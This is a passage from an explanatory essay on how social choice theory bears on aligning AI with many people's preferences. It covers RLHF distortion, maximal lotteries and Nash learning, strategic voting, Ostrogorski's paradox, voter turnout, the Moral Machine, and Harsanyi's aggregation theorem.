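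This happens because the loss depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The two options in the unanimous pair have almost the same features, so any weights give them almost the same score. If the worse option scores 0.001 above the better one, each comparison between them adds only 0.0005 more to the loss than a tie would. A change of weights that causes this error can easily lower the total loss by improving the fit on pairs with very different features.

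The theorem covers a wide family of losses, including Bradley–Terry. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to more complex reward models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). The proof shows only that a reversal can happen, and perfect agreement is rare in practice. Ge and colleagues also devised a rule that avoids reversals by applying a version of the Copeland rule only to rankings that respect unanimity. An and colleagues point out that this rule's objective is not differentiable, which makes it hard to combine with the usual way of training neural networks.

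### What comparisons hide

Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a car park. Twenty residents value the pool at 1 and the car park at 0. The other 80 value the car park at 0.1 and the pool at 0. If these numbers are comparable between people, the pool is worth 0.2 per resident on average and the car park 0.08. But if everyone votes for the option they value more, the car park wins 80 to 20.

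People do not always choose so reliably. They are more likely to pick the option they like less when they care little about the difference. The Bradley–Terry model can describe this for each person separately. If a person values two options at u and v, the probability that they choose the first is σ(β(u − v)), where a larger β means more reliable choices. With β = 5, the pool's supporters choose the pool 99 per cent of the time, while the car park's supporters choose the car park only 62 per cent of the time. The average vote is then almost exactly 50 to 50.

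That is closer to the truth than 80 to 20, but still misleading. The pool's supporters care ten times as much as the others, but their chance of choosing their favourite exceeds 50 per cent by only about four times as much. That chance can't go above 100 per cent, so it rises more slowly the more people care. An even vote could also come from a town where nobody cares either way.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value can be lost this way. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any choice could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the available value. The definition puts everyone's values on a common scale from 0 to 1, which assumes that values can be meaningfully compared between people.

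They first show that some loss is unavoidable. Take the pool example and add many more options that are just like the car park. Every pair of options now splits the voters evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes the pool from the rest, and any method can only guess. If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

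however many people answer. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, the same as the pool's advantage over the car park.

RLHF does worse. When developers don't limit how far training may change the model, RLHF's distortion is always above D(β) and is at least about β when β is large. It is at most D(β)², which is about 6.4 for β = 5.

In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model from the original. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people like *c* best, but the original model almost never produces it, and the limit keeps it rare. The choice is effectively between *a*, which most people value slightly, and *b*, which only a tiny minority values, though very highly. Nearly all the comparisons are against *c*. Most people prefer *c* to both *a* and *b*, so the minority's firm support is enough for *b* to win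 slightly more often than *a*. RLHF then moves the model towards *b*, although people value *a* far more on average.

These bounds describe the worst populations the model allows, so actual losses could be much smaller. The same reasoning applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The top-ranked language model therefore may not be the most useful on average.

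### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A *maximal lottery* assigns each option a probability so that no other option or lottery beats it on average. This means that if one option is drawn from the maximal lottery and a second from any other lottery, a randomly chosen person prefers the second option at most half the time.

In the budget example, A beats B by 34 votes, B beats C by 36, and C beats A by 30. The maximal lottery gives each plan a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 36 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 34 per cent. Against A, the lottery loses by 34 votes when it draws B and wins by 30 when it draws C. It ties with A on average, because 0.30 × 34 equals 0.34 × 30, and it also ties with B and with C. Adding B2 doesn't change the lottery, because B2 loses to it by an average of 30 votes.

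*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, without giving each response a single score. They then train the language model against versions of itself, aiming for a mix of responses that no rival would beat more than half the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method is at most D(β), the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The proof starts from a bound on the curve σ. For any values u and v between 0 and 1,

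σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Let u be the value to a person of a response from the Nash method, and v the value to that person of a response from the best possible policy. The Nash method wins at least half of its contests against any rival, including the best policy, so the left side is at least 0 on average, and the right side must be too. The best policy's average value is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(β) times that of the Nash method. The result still holds when developers limit how far the model may change, as long as the best policy obeys the same limit.

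Whether a lottery is an acceptable way to settle a disagreement depends on the decision. A lottery at least avoids favouring one option through an arbitrary rule. A user who dislikes the style of one response can also ask for another, while residents have to live with a budget for the year. A lottery is a poor way to settle a question with a correct answer, since the votes do not show whether people have different tastes or some of them are mistaken.

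A maximal lottery also does not give minorities a share of the results. If 51 of 100 residents prefer plan A to every other plan, the lottery always picks A, however strongly the other 49 object. Its low distortion is a guarantee about the average, so some groups can still do badly.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids some of this conflict by giving different people different responses. Suppose half of users value only response 1 and half value only response 2. Any single lottery satisfies users half the time on average, but an AI whose responses depend on the kind of user can satisfy everyone. The paper's method achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap.

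They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method assumes that the AI knows which groups each user belongs to and can treat those groups differently, which isn't possible when a town has to choose one budget for everyone.

### Asking richer questions

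Several recent papers try to recover the missing information by collecting slightly more from each person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average value, but not to learn how unequally people value it. Two comparisons per person, or one in which people can say that their preference is strong, are enough to learn the whole distribution of preferences in the population. Designers could then choose an option that is slightly worse on average but leaves fewer people badly off.

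The claim about one comparison seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who show that one comparison per person can miss the best option by a wide margin. The results differ because their assumptions differ. Ge and colleagues describe each person by a list of weights on the features of a response, and scale every list to the same overall size. This scaling means nobody can care more overall than anyone else, which rules out cases like the town with the pool, where 20 residents care ten times as much as the other 80. Ge and colleagues also assume that developers can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

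Existing data may not supply even two usable comparisons per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes a collection of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Many datasets also do not record who gave which answer, so researchers cannot tell which answers came from the same person.

Another approach is to show people three responses and ask which is best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses an old puzzle about buses to illustrate why this helps. Half of travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and travellers are evenly split between red buses from two companies. A Bradley–Terry model treats these as three equal options and predicts that two-thirds of travellers will choose a red bus, when only half will. Pairwise choices cannot correct the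 mistake, because every pair splits evenly whether or not the people who like one red bus also like the other. When travellers choose among all three buses, half choose the blue one, which reveals that the same people like both red buses.

Their proof assumes that the values people place on the options follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-option version of the bell curve. This assumption fits a population whose tastes vary around a common centre better than one split into opposed camps, like the town with its three blocs.

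Developers could also record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a set amount. People with a strong preference reach that point quickly. The researchers can therefore estimate the average strength of preference in a population from a single anonymous choice per person by giving more weight to quick choices. On simulated data, and on data from an experiment about choices over time, their estimates kept improving with more answers, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at the wrong value.

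The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people are more careful, they will take longer and the estimate will treat them as caring less. Comparing strength of preference between people also depends on this assumption, because response times alone don't make it comparable. Long responses add reading time, which complicates the estimate, although the researchers describe an adjustment for time that people spend on things other than deciding.

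Some of what people want does not show up in any comparison of two options. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give proportionality and equal treatment as examples, because what these principles require in one case can depend on what happens in others. A resident who wants each district to get its fair share cannot say whether a park should go to the north or the south without knowing where the rest of the money goes. People may also feel torn between two things they care about, and if they are forced to choose, their answer records a preference they do not firmly hold. In Flanigan and Si's model, letting people say they cannot decide can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want.

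## What a ballot does and does not report

The methods described so far treat each answer as a report of what someone prefers, perhaps with some random error. But ballots can differ from preferences in systematic ways. Voters may try to influence the result, vote for a package that includes policies they dislike, or blame a government for something it did not cause. Some people affected by the result never vote.

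### Voting strategically

Suppose the town in the budget example uses plurality voting, in which each resident names one plan and the plan with the most votes wins. If everyone names their favourite, A wins with 35 votes, against 33 for B and 32 for C. But A is the last choice of B's supporters. If four of them vote for C instead, C wins with 36 votes, against 35 for A and 29 for B, and all four prefer that to A winning. An AI that treated each vote as a first choice would wrongly conclude that more residents favour C than B.

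Other residents can do the same. A's supporters like C least, so eight of them could vote for B and make it win with 37 votes. Eleven of C's supporters could then vote for A to stop B from winning. The totals would keep changing even though nobody's preferences had changed.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is almost unavoidable. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to any rule that accepts all possible rankings and picks a single winner, as long as at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter always gets their favourite of those options, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting.

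Under Borda scoring, which ordinary reward models approximate, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If six of B's supporters moved C to first place on their ballots, C would go from last place to winning, with 103 points to A's 102.

The theorem does not show how often such chances arise. To use one, voters also need some idea of how others will vote. Conitzer and colleagues note that not knowing this may weaken the temptation, although designers cannot rely on it. An AI that polls the same town every year and publishes the results would give residents that information.

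People may exaggerate their ratings to sway the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the system takes the average, the first person can pull the result down from 5 to 4 by giving it 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategyproof if people only want the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about rules that must handle all preferences, because these preferences are limited to single-peaked ones.

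### What it costs to prevent manipulation

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study people who misreport their preferences to influence how an AI behaves. In one of their examples, two people each care about a different feature of a response, such as detail and friendliness. Response *a* scores ½ on both features, while response *b* scores ¾ on detail and 0 on friendliness. The two people's values add up to 1 for *a* and ¾ for *b*, so a system that maximises the total picks *a*. But if the person who cares about detail pretends to dislike friendliness, the totals become ½ for *a* and ¾ for *b*, and the system picks *b*. That person gains ¼ and the other loses ½.

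A single strategic person can provably make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. But with *k* people giving feedback, no strategyproof method, meaning one that prevents such manipulation altogether, can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average value, or 1 per cent for 100 people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method must in effect either follow one person or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, everyone else hates that person's choice, or both options are nearly worthless.

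The proposed remedy estimates how much each person cares about each feature and takes the median for each, with an allowance for uncertainty. People can then gain only a little by lying, and the gain shrinks as each person answers more questions. However, the guarantee assumes that the AI can adjust every feature independently. A town with a fixed budget can't do that, because spending more on parks leaves less for roads.

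A lottery can also remove the incentive to lie. Under a method called *random dictatorship*, the town would draw one ballot at random and fund the plan at the top of it. A resident's ballot would matter only if it were drawn, and then an honest ballot would serve them best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train a single model that gives everyone the same average results as drawing a person at random for each decision.

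They prove that this can lose almost all of the available value when a few people strongly want one option and most people slightly prefer the other, as in the town choosing between a pool and a car park. When they tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and accidents involving self-driving cars, it lost only a limited share of the best achievable value, because those extreme conflicts did not arise.

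Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof under certain conditions, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. The results differ because people can report different things. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise estimate how strongly each person feels, which rewards exaggeration. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the AI chooses between two responses at a time, people always pick the one they prefer, and each choice only shifts the odds between those two. With three or more options at once, as in the Borda example, people can again gain by lying.

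### Votes in the redistribution game

Koster and colleagues, who trained an AI to design a popular redistribution scheme, also used a lottery. If three of a group's four players voted for a scheme, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing under it in the final rounds. Each vote therefore raised the chance of the scheme it was cast for, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

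The main comparison had 2,508 players. One player in each group received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a player's vote was how much the player got back relative to their starting coins, so the researchers based their simulated players' votes on that alone.

This simple model of voters worked well only with a realistic model of how people play. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating real people. When starting coins were unequal, its scheme was designed to please the majority, so it paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 new players, 57 per cent preferred the original scheme because they had seen what the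 second one did.

It is harder to tell why people liked the winning scheme. It took 64.5 per cent of the vote against its closest rival when everyone started with the same number of coins, but only 47.4 per cent, about an even split, when starting amounts were most unequal. Koster and colleagues conclude that people like schemes that penalise players who contribute little. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues note in *Deep mechanism design* (2025) that the scheme over-rewarded contributions when players started with equal coins, which may have helped them learn more quickly that contributing pays. People could have voted for the penalties or for the higher earnings, and the ballots do not distinguish between these reasons.

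Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know their behaviour will train an AI may try to sway the AI. The lottery removed any reason to vote dishonestly about the next few rounds, but it would not stop someone from voting to influence how the AI treats later players.

### Voting for packages

In elections, people usually choose between packages of policies. Suppose five voters choose between two parties, X and Y, which disagree about bus lanes, library hours and parking charges. The table shows which party each voter agrees with on each issue. Everyone votes for the party they agree with on more issues.

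| Voter | Bus lanes | Library hours | Parking charges | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

X wins by 3 votes to 2, yet on each issue three of the five voters agree with Y. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named this *Ostrogorski's paradox* in 1976, after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties.

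An AI that took X's victory as support for X's policies would be wrong about all three. It can infer only that most voters prefer X's package to Y's. It could infer more from a larger win. Everyone who votes for X agrees with it on at least two of the three issues, so if X gets a share *p* of the vote, its average support across the issues is at least 2*p*/3. Once *p* reaches three-quarters, that average is at least one-half, so at least half the voters must agree with X on some issue, though the result does not show which one.

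Voters could instead be asked about each issue separately. In the example, that would give them all of Y's policies, although three of the five would rather have all of X's. Neither result is clearly right, because the answer depends on how much the voters care about each issue. In the table, they are assumed to care about all three equally. If voter 1 cared mainly about parking charges, that voter would choose Y, and Y would win the election too.

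Separate votes work best when the issues are independent. People may want longer library hours only if parking stays cheap, or may vote for two projects when the town can afford just one. The AI would then need to know what people think of the combinations, and ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 possible combinations.

### Reward and blame

Many voters reward governments for good times and punish them for bad ones, which political scientists call *retrospective voting*. Such votes could be useful to an AI because people can notice that their lives have improved without understanding the policies involved, though they still need to know whether the government was responsible.

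The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters often blame leaders for events they did not control. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's beach counties by about three percentage points that November. They also find that voters punish the president's party for droughts and floods, and estimate that Al Gore lost 2.8 million votes for this reason in the 2000 presidential election. An AI that learned from such votes might abandon a good policy because voters had punished the president's party for a drought.

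The evidence that shark attacks hurt the president's party in elections is weak. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) compared fatal attacks across the United States with presidential election results from 1872 to 2012 and found little sign of an effect. The effect in New Jersey shrank when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and similar tests often found an "effect" where no attack had happened. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis in a published reply.

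A well-known result about sport is also in doubt. Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo (2010) found that when a local college football team won shortly before an election, the party in office gained about 1.6 percentage points. Fowler and Pablo Montagnes (2015) concluded that this was probably chance. The apparent effect was larger where people cared less about college football, and professional games, which are more popular, had no effect.

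Droughts and floods are a stronger case, but punishing a government after a disaster may not be a mistake, because voters can learn from the disaster how well the government prepared and how it copes. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded much more strongly to how those officials handled requests for disaster aid. Votes lost after a flood may therefore reflect both misplaced blame and fair criticism, and an AI would have to separate them.

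In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defend voters by arguing that individual errors cancel out in a large group. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 voters know that plan B is better and vote for it, while the other 9,000 choose at random between two plans. Plan B would get about 5,500 votes on average, and it is almost certain to win because chance will rarely move the total by more than about 100.

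However, this requires the errors to be independent. If a drought lowers the probability that each of the 9,000 votes for B from 50 to 44 per cent, B can expect 4,960 votes and will probably lose. A larger electorate would make that wrong result more certain. Bartels (1996) found evidence of such shared errors by estimating how American voters would have chosen if they had all been as well informed as the best-informed people like them. Presidents running for re-election did almost five points better than they would have if voters had been that well informed.

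The failed replications weaken the claim that voters react to plainly irrelevant events, but they do not show that errors cancel out. An AI could reduce the problem by comparing towns that had a drought with similar towns that did not, though it can only correct for influences it knows about and can measure.

### Who does not answer

About 60 per cent of registered voters voted in the United Kingdom's 2024 general election. Those who stayed at home may have been content, but they may also have been ill, busy, or convinced that their vote would change nothing. In the budget example, if three of A's 35 supporters stayed at home and everyone else voted honestly, B would win the plurality vote with 33 votes to 32 for each of the other options.

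Low turnout can change results if non-voters want different things from voters. They did in Australia, where states made voting compulsory at different times in the early twentieth century. Fowler (2013) estimates that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points.

Other people cannot vote at all. Most countries limit national elections to citizens, although New Zealand lets permanent residents vote. Children under 16 cannot vote in national elections either, though they will live longest with decisions about schools or the climate. Higher turnout would not help an AI learn what these people want. Surveys can reach non-citizens and older children, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people may have to represent small children and animals. The AI would then learn from a representative's judgement of what a child needs.

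Surveys can also misrepresent a population, even when the sample is very large. Valerie Bradley and colleagues (2021) examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week during the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2021, it overestimated by 17 percentage points the share of American adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of ten people. Researchers can give more weight to groups that answer less often, but this works only if the people who answer resemble those in their group who don't. The Facebook survey had this error even after its responses were weighted by age and sex.

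Developers of language models often hire people through online labour platforms to compare responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that when these workers are unrepresentative, the model does not follow society's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that whoever chooses the people in the pool also decides, in effect, how much each view counts.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) note that the people an AI affects are typically not the ones who label its data. They want those people to have a say at every stage, including the decision whether to build the system at all. They also think the public should decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but they accept that finding and including marginalised groups takes work that no voting formula can replace.

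### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and every option kills someone. For example, the car could hit a wall and kill its three passengers, including a young girl, or swerve and kill a man and his dog who are crossing on a red light. Its creators designed it to study how people judge such cases.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned the answers into a system that could make the choice. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. From each person's answers, they estimated how much weight that person gave to features such as the number of victims and their age. They then averaged everyone's weights into a single list. The car would use this list to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the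 highest score, but only if it could not avoid the accident and the law did not settle the matter.

Averaging people's weights in advance means that the car does not have to consult a million models in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once the weights are averaged into a single list, a wide range of voting rules, including plurality, Borda and Copeland, all choose the option with the highest score. The choice among these rules makes no difference because the combined model represents society's disagreements as random variation around one set of scores. Averaging the weights has already settled the conflicts, including any majority cycles, before any of these rules is applied.

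The participants were also self-selected. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the website, reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that most of those who gave their demographic details were men, had been to college, and were in their twenties or thirties. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the same data but treats each of 137 countries as one voter, so large countries do not dominate. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete responses, and equal weighting does not make a country's visitors to the site typical of its population.

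Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object to the averaging itself. They model two groups, each with members who all agree among themselves, and ask how often the smaller group gets its way when the groups disagree. Even if everyone states their preferences honestly, the smaller group wins a smaller share of these disputes than its share of the population. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, but only about an eighth if they disagree about five-sixths of them.

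The minority does worse if people report strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report. If the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

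Averaging gives the smaller group more influence than a vote on each dilemma would, since it would lose every vote. The objection is therefore that averaging gives minorities less than a proportional share, which matters only if they are entitled to one. The result about strategic answers is also more relevant to future systems than to the existing data, since visitors to the website had little reason to lie when no car was going to act on their answers.

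Using the median weights would stop individuals from gaining by lying, but in this model the majority would win every dispute even if everyone answered honestly. Random dictatorship, which follows the views of one randomly chosen person, is also strategyproof and would give the minority exactly its proportional share. But some economists think it leaves too much to chance for important decisions, and it would be hard to defend to a victim's family a car that followed one stranger's views about whom to kill. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can resolve such conflicts, and suggest that the groups also need ways to discuss them.

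## Adding satisfaction scores across people

Rankings leave out how much each resident cares, and a survey can ask. Suppose residents rate how satisfied they would be with each plan, from 0 to 10:

| Residents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 33 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 32 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 502 | 373 | 625 |

Each person's ranking is the same as before, and the majorities still form a cycle. But C now wins easily, because a step from one plan to the next is worth 5 points to C's supporters and only 1 point to everyone else. Totals always produce a consistent ranking. A plan's total depends only on the scores for that plan, so adding a near-copy such as B2 would not change A's or C's total unless people changed their scores for those plans. Arrow's theorem therefore seems not to apply to the survey.

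Now suppose that C's supporters feel no more strongly than anyone else but use more of the scale. Their scores of 10, 5 and 0 mean the same as other residents' 6, 5 and 4. The true totals, which equal the Borda scores plus 400, are then 502 for A, 501 for B and 497 for C, so A wins.

The residents give the same answers in both cases, so the AI cannot tell from the scores alone which plan should win. It also needs an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person gains more than another or is better off.

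### How more information allows more rules

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how learning more about people's welfare lets an observer choose from more rules for aggregating it. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues that voting suits elections and committee decisions but not judgements of social welfare, because votes give no direct way to compare one person's well-being with another's.

Sen replaces each person's ranking with numbers, called *utilities*, and then identifies which changes to the numbers make no difference. If only the order of each person's numbers matters, we can replace them with any others in the same order. If we can compare the gaps between options across people, we can add a different constant to each person's numbers, or multiply everyone's by the same positive factor, without changing whose gap is bigger. A rule that uses only this information must give the same result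 after any such change.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out which rules then satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions:

| What the AI can compare | Example | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order | Ann prefers A to B | Dictatorship only |
| Gaps within one person | Ann's gap between A and B is twice her gap between B and C | Dictatorship only |
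| Gaps between people | Ann gains more from A than Bob loses | Weighted sums of utilities |
| Levels between people | Ann is worse off under A than Bob is under B | Rules that follow one person in each outcome, such as the worst-off |
| Gaps and levels between people | Both of the last two | Sums, worst-off rules and some compromises between them |

Asking people how strongly they feel does not by itself escape Arrow's result, as the second row shows. Independence lets the rule look only at the two plans it is comparing, and one person's gap between two plans can be measured only against another gap. Comparisons between people, however, are enough to escape Arrow's result even if they show only who is better off.

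Nebel (2023) stresses in *The Sum of Well-Being* that adding utilities requires much more than being able to compare one person's number with another's. Suppose Ann gains more from a change than Bob loses, and Bob loses more than Cara does. The total could still go up or down, because Bob's and Cara's losses together may exceed Ann's gain. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of people's utility gaps between the two plans being compared, it must either be a dictatorship or add up the utilities of two people and ignore everyone else.

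The AI can use other plans to get the missing measurements. If Cara's loss is as large as the difference in Bob's satisfaction between two other plans, the AI can express both losses on Bob's scale and add them.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that anyone who accepts some modest principles about risk must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. In his argument, utilities come from preferences between lotteries over outcomes. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, we can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These numbers are called *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*. For example, if Ann is indifferent between getting outcome B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, her utility for B is halfway between her utilities for A and C.

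Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem three premises, for a fixed group of people:

- *Individual rationality.* The ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each person satisfies the axioms.
- *Social rationality.* The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- *Pareto.* If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

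The overall value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and so on.

Two people are enough to show why. The Pareto premise makes the overall value of an outcome depend only on their utilities, so write S(x, y) for its value when Ann has x and Bob has y. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each of them an average of ½. So does a coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both lotteries are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so they must be equally good overall:

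S(1, 0) + S(0, 1) = S(1, 1) + S(0, 0).

It follows that S(1, 1) − S(0, 1) = S(1, 0) − S(0, 0), so an extra point for Ann adds the same overall value whether Bob has 1 or 0. Similarly, 1 for certain is as good for Ann as a coin toss between 2 and 0, so her second point must add as much as her first. Applying these two steps to every level of utility shows that S must be a weighted sum. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes a mistake in Harsanyi's own proof, but later writers proved the theorem in other ways.

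One of the two coin tosses always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while the other always leaves one of them with nothing. Greaves points out that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to deny the Pareto premise for lotteries. She also reports an objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that everyone may favour a gamble only because they are wrong about the odds. Mongin and d'Aspremont accept people's authority over their own tastes but not over matters of fact.

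### Is it a sum of welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between lotteries and need not measure welfare. Suppose Ann's welfare would be 9 under one plan, 4 under another and 1 under a third. She is cautious, so she is indifferent between 4 for certain and a coin toss between 9 and 1, even though the toss averages 5. We can then represent her choices with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the square roots of her welfare levels.

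If Bob is the same and both have equal weight, an outcome that gives them welfare of 9 and 1 has the same utility sum, 4, as an outcome that gives them 4 each. But total welfare is 10 in the first and 8 in the second. Harsanyi's sum would therefore give extra weight to gains for the worse off, which is *prioritarianism*, a rival to the utilitarian view that only total welfare matters.

Sen therefore called Harsanyi's result "primarily a representation theorem". Weymark argued that even adding the scores is a convention. Other numbers could represent the same preferences without adding up to the overall value.

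In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend a link between utility and welfare. They imagine an observer who already ranks definite outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. Total welfare and a weighted sum of utilities must then rank definite outcomes in the same order. They prove that this requires each person's utility to be a straight-line function of that person's welfare. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

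The argument depends on the assumption about lotteries. It fails for Ann and Bob, because total welfare is higher in the unequal outcome while the sum of their utilities is the same in both. Someone who thinks people can reasonably be cautious about their own welfare will not accept it.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were not precise enough to settle whether one gain was twice as large as another. In her view, Harsanyi offered a sensible way to make them precise, so his dispute with Sen is about words. Whoever is right, an AI that accepts the premises and gives Ann and Bob equal weight must treat the two outcomes as equally good.

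Survey scores raise a further difficulty because they do not come from choices between lotteries. A resident who scores plans A, B and C at 6, 5 and 4 might still refuse to swap B for a coin toss between A and C. Harsanyi's theorem then gives no reason to add those scores. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a way to train language models on conflicting preferences. It uses Harsanyi's sum as its model of what to maximise, but acknowledges that its utilities concern definite outcomes rather than lotteries.

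### Whose points count for how much

Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the overall ranking stays the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is already meaningful. Telling the AI to treat everyone equally does not solve this, because the AI first needs a unit for comparing their utilities.

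*Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* defends Harsanyi's view that a broadly utilitarian theory follows even if we cannot compare people's well-being. That would still justify adding weighted satisfaction scores, but an AI would need to know the weights to choose a budget.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for an external unit for comparing people's utilities. If everyone values an extra pound by the same amount however much they already have, we can measure each person's utility in pounds. More generally, they call people's utilities comparable if some change of adjustable size, such as handing out money, raises everyone's utility by exactly that size from any starting point. They prove that a planner who relies on such a unit and meets conditions like Arrow's, including equal treatment, must add the utilities.

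The budget example has no such unit if the AI can offer only lotteries over the three plans. If every resident values their middle plan halfway between the other two, any change in the probabilities that helps two of the blocs hurts the third. Money could provide a unit, but a resident who would pay £500 for C would then outweigh four who would each pay £100 for A, even if the first would pay more only because they were richer. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their units measure what people feel.

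A simpler approach is to *normalise* the scores, which means rescaling each person's answers by a fixed rule before adding them. There are several ways to do this:

- *Equal ranges.* Everyone's worst plan gets 0 and their best gets 1, with the others in proportion. A gets 51 points, B gets 50.5 and C gets 48.5.
- *Equal variance.* Everyone's scores have the same average squared distance from their own mean. The order is again A, B, C, because every resident's scores are evenly spaced.
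- *One person, one vote.* Everyone's favourite gets 1 and the rest get 0, as in plurality voting, so A again comes first.

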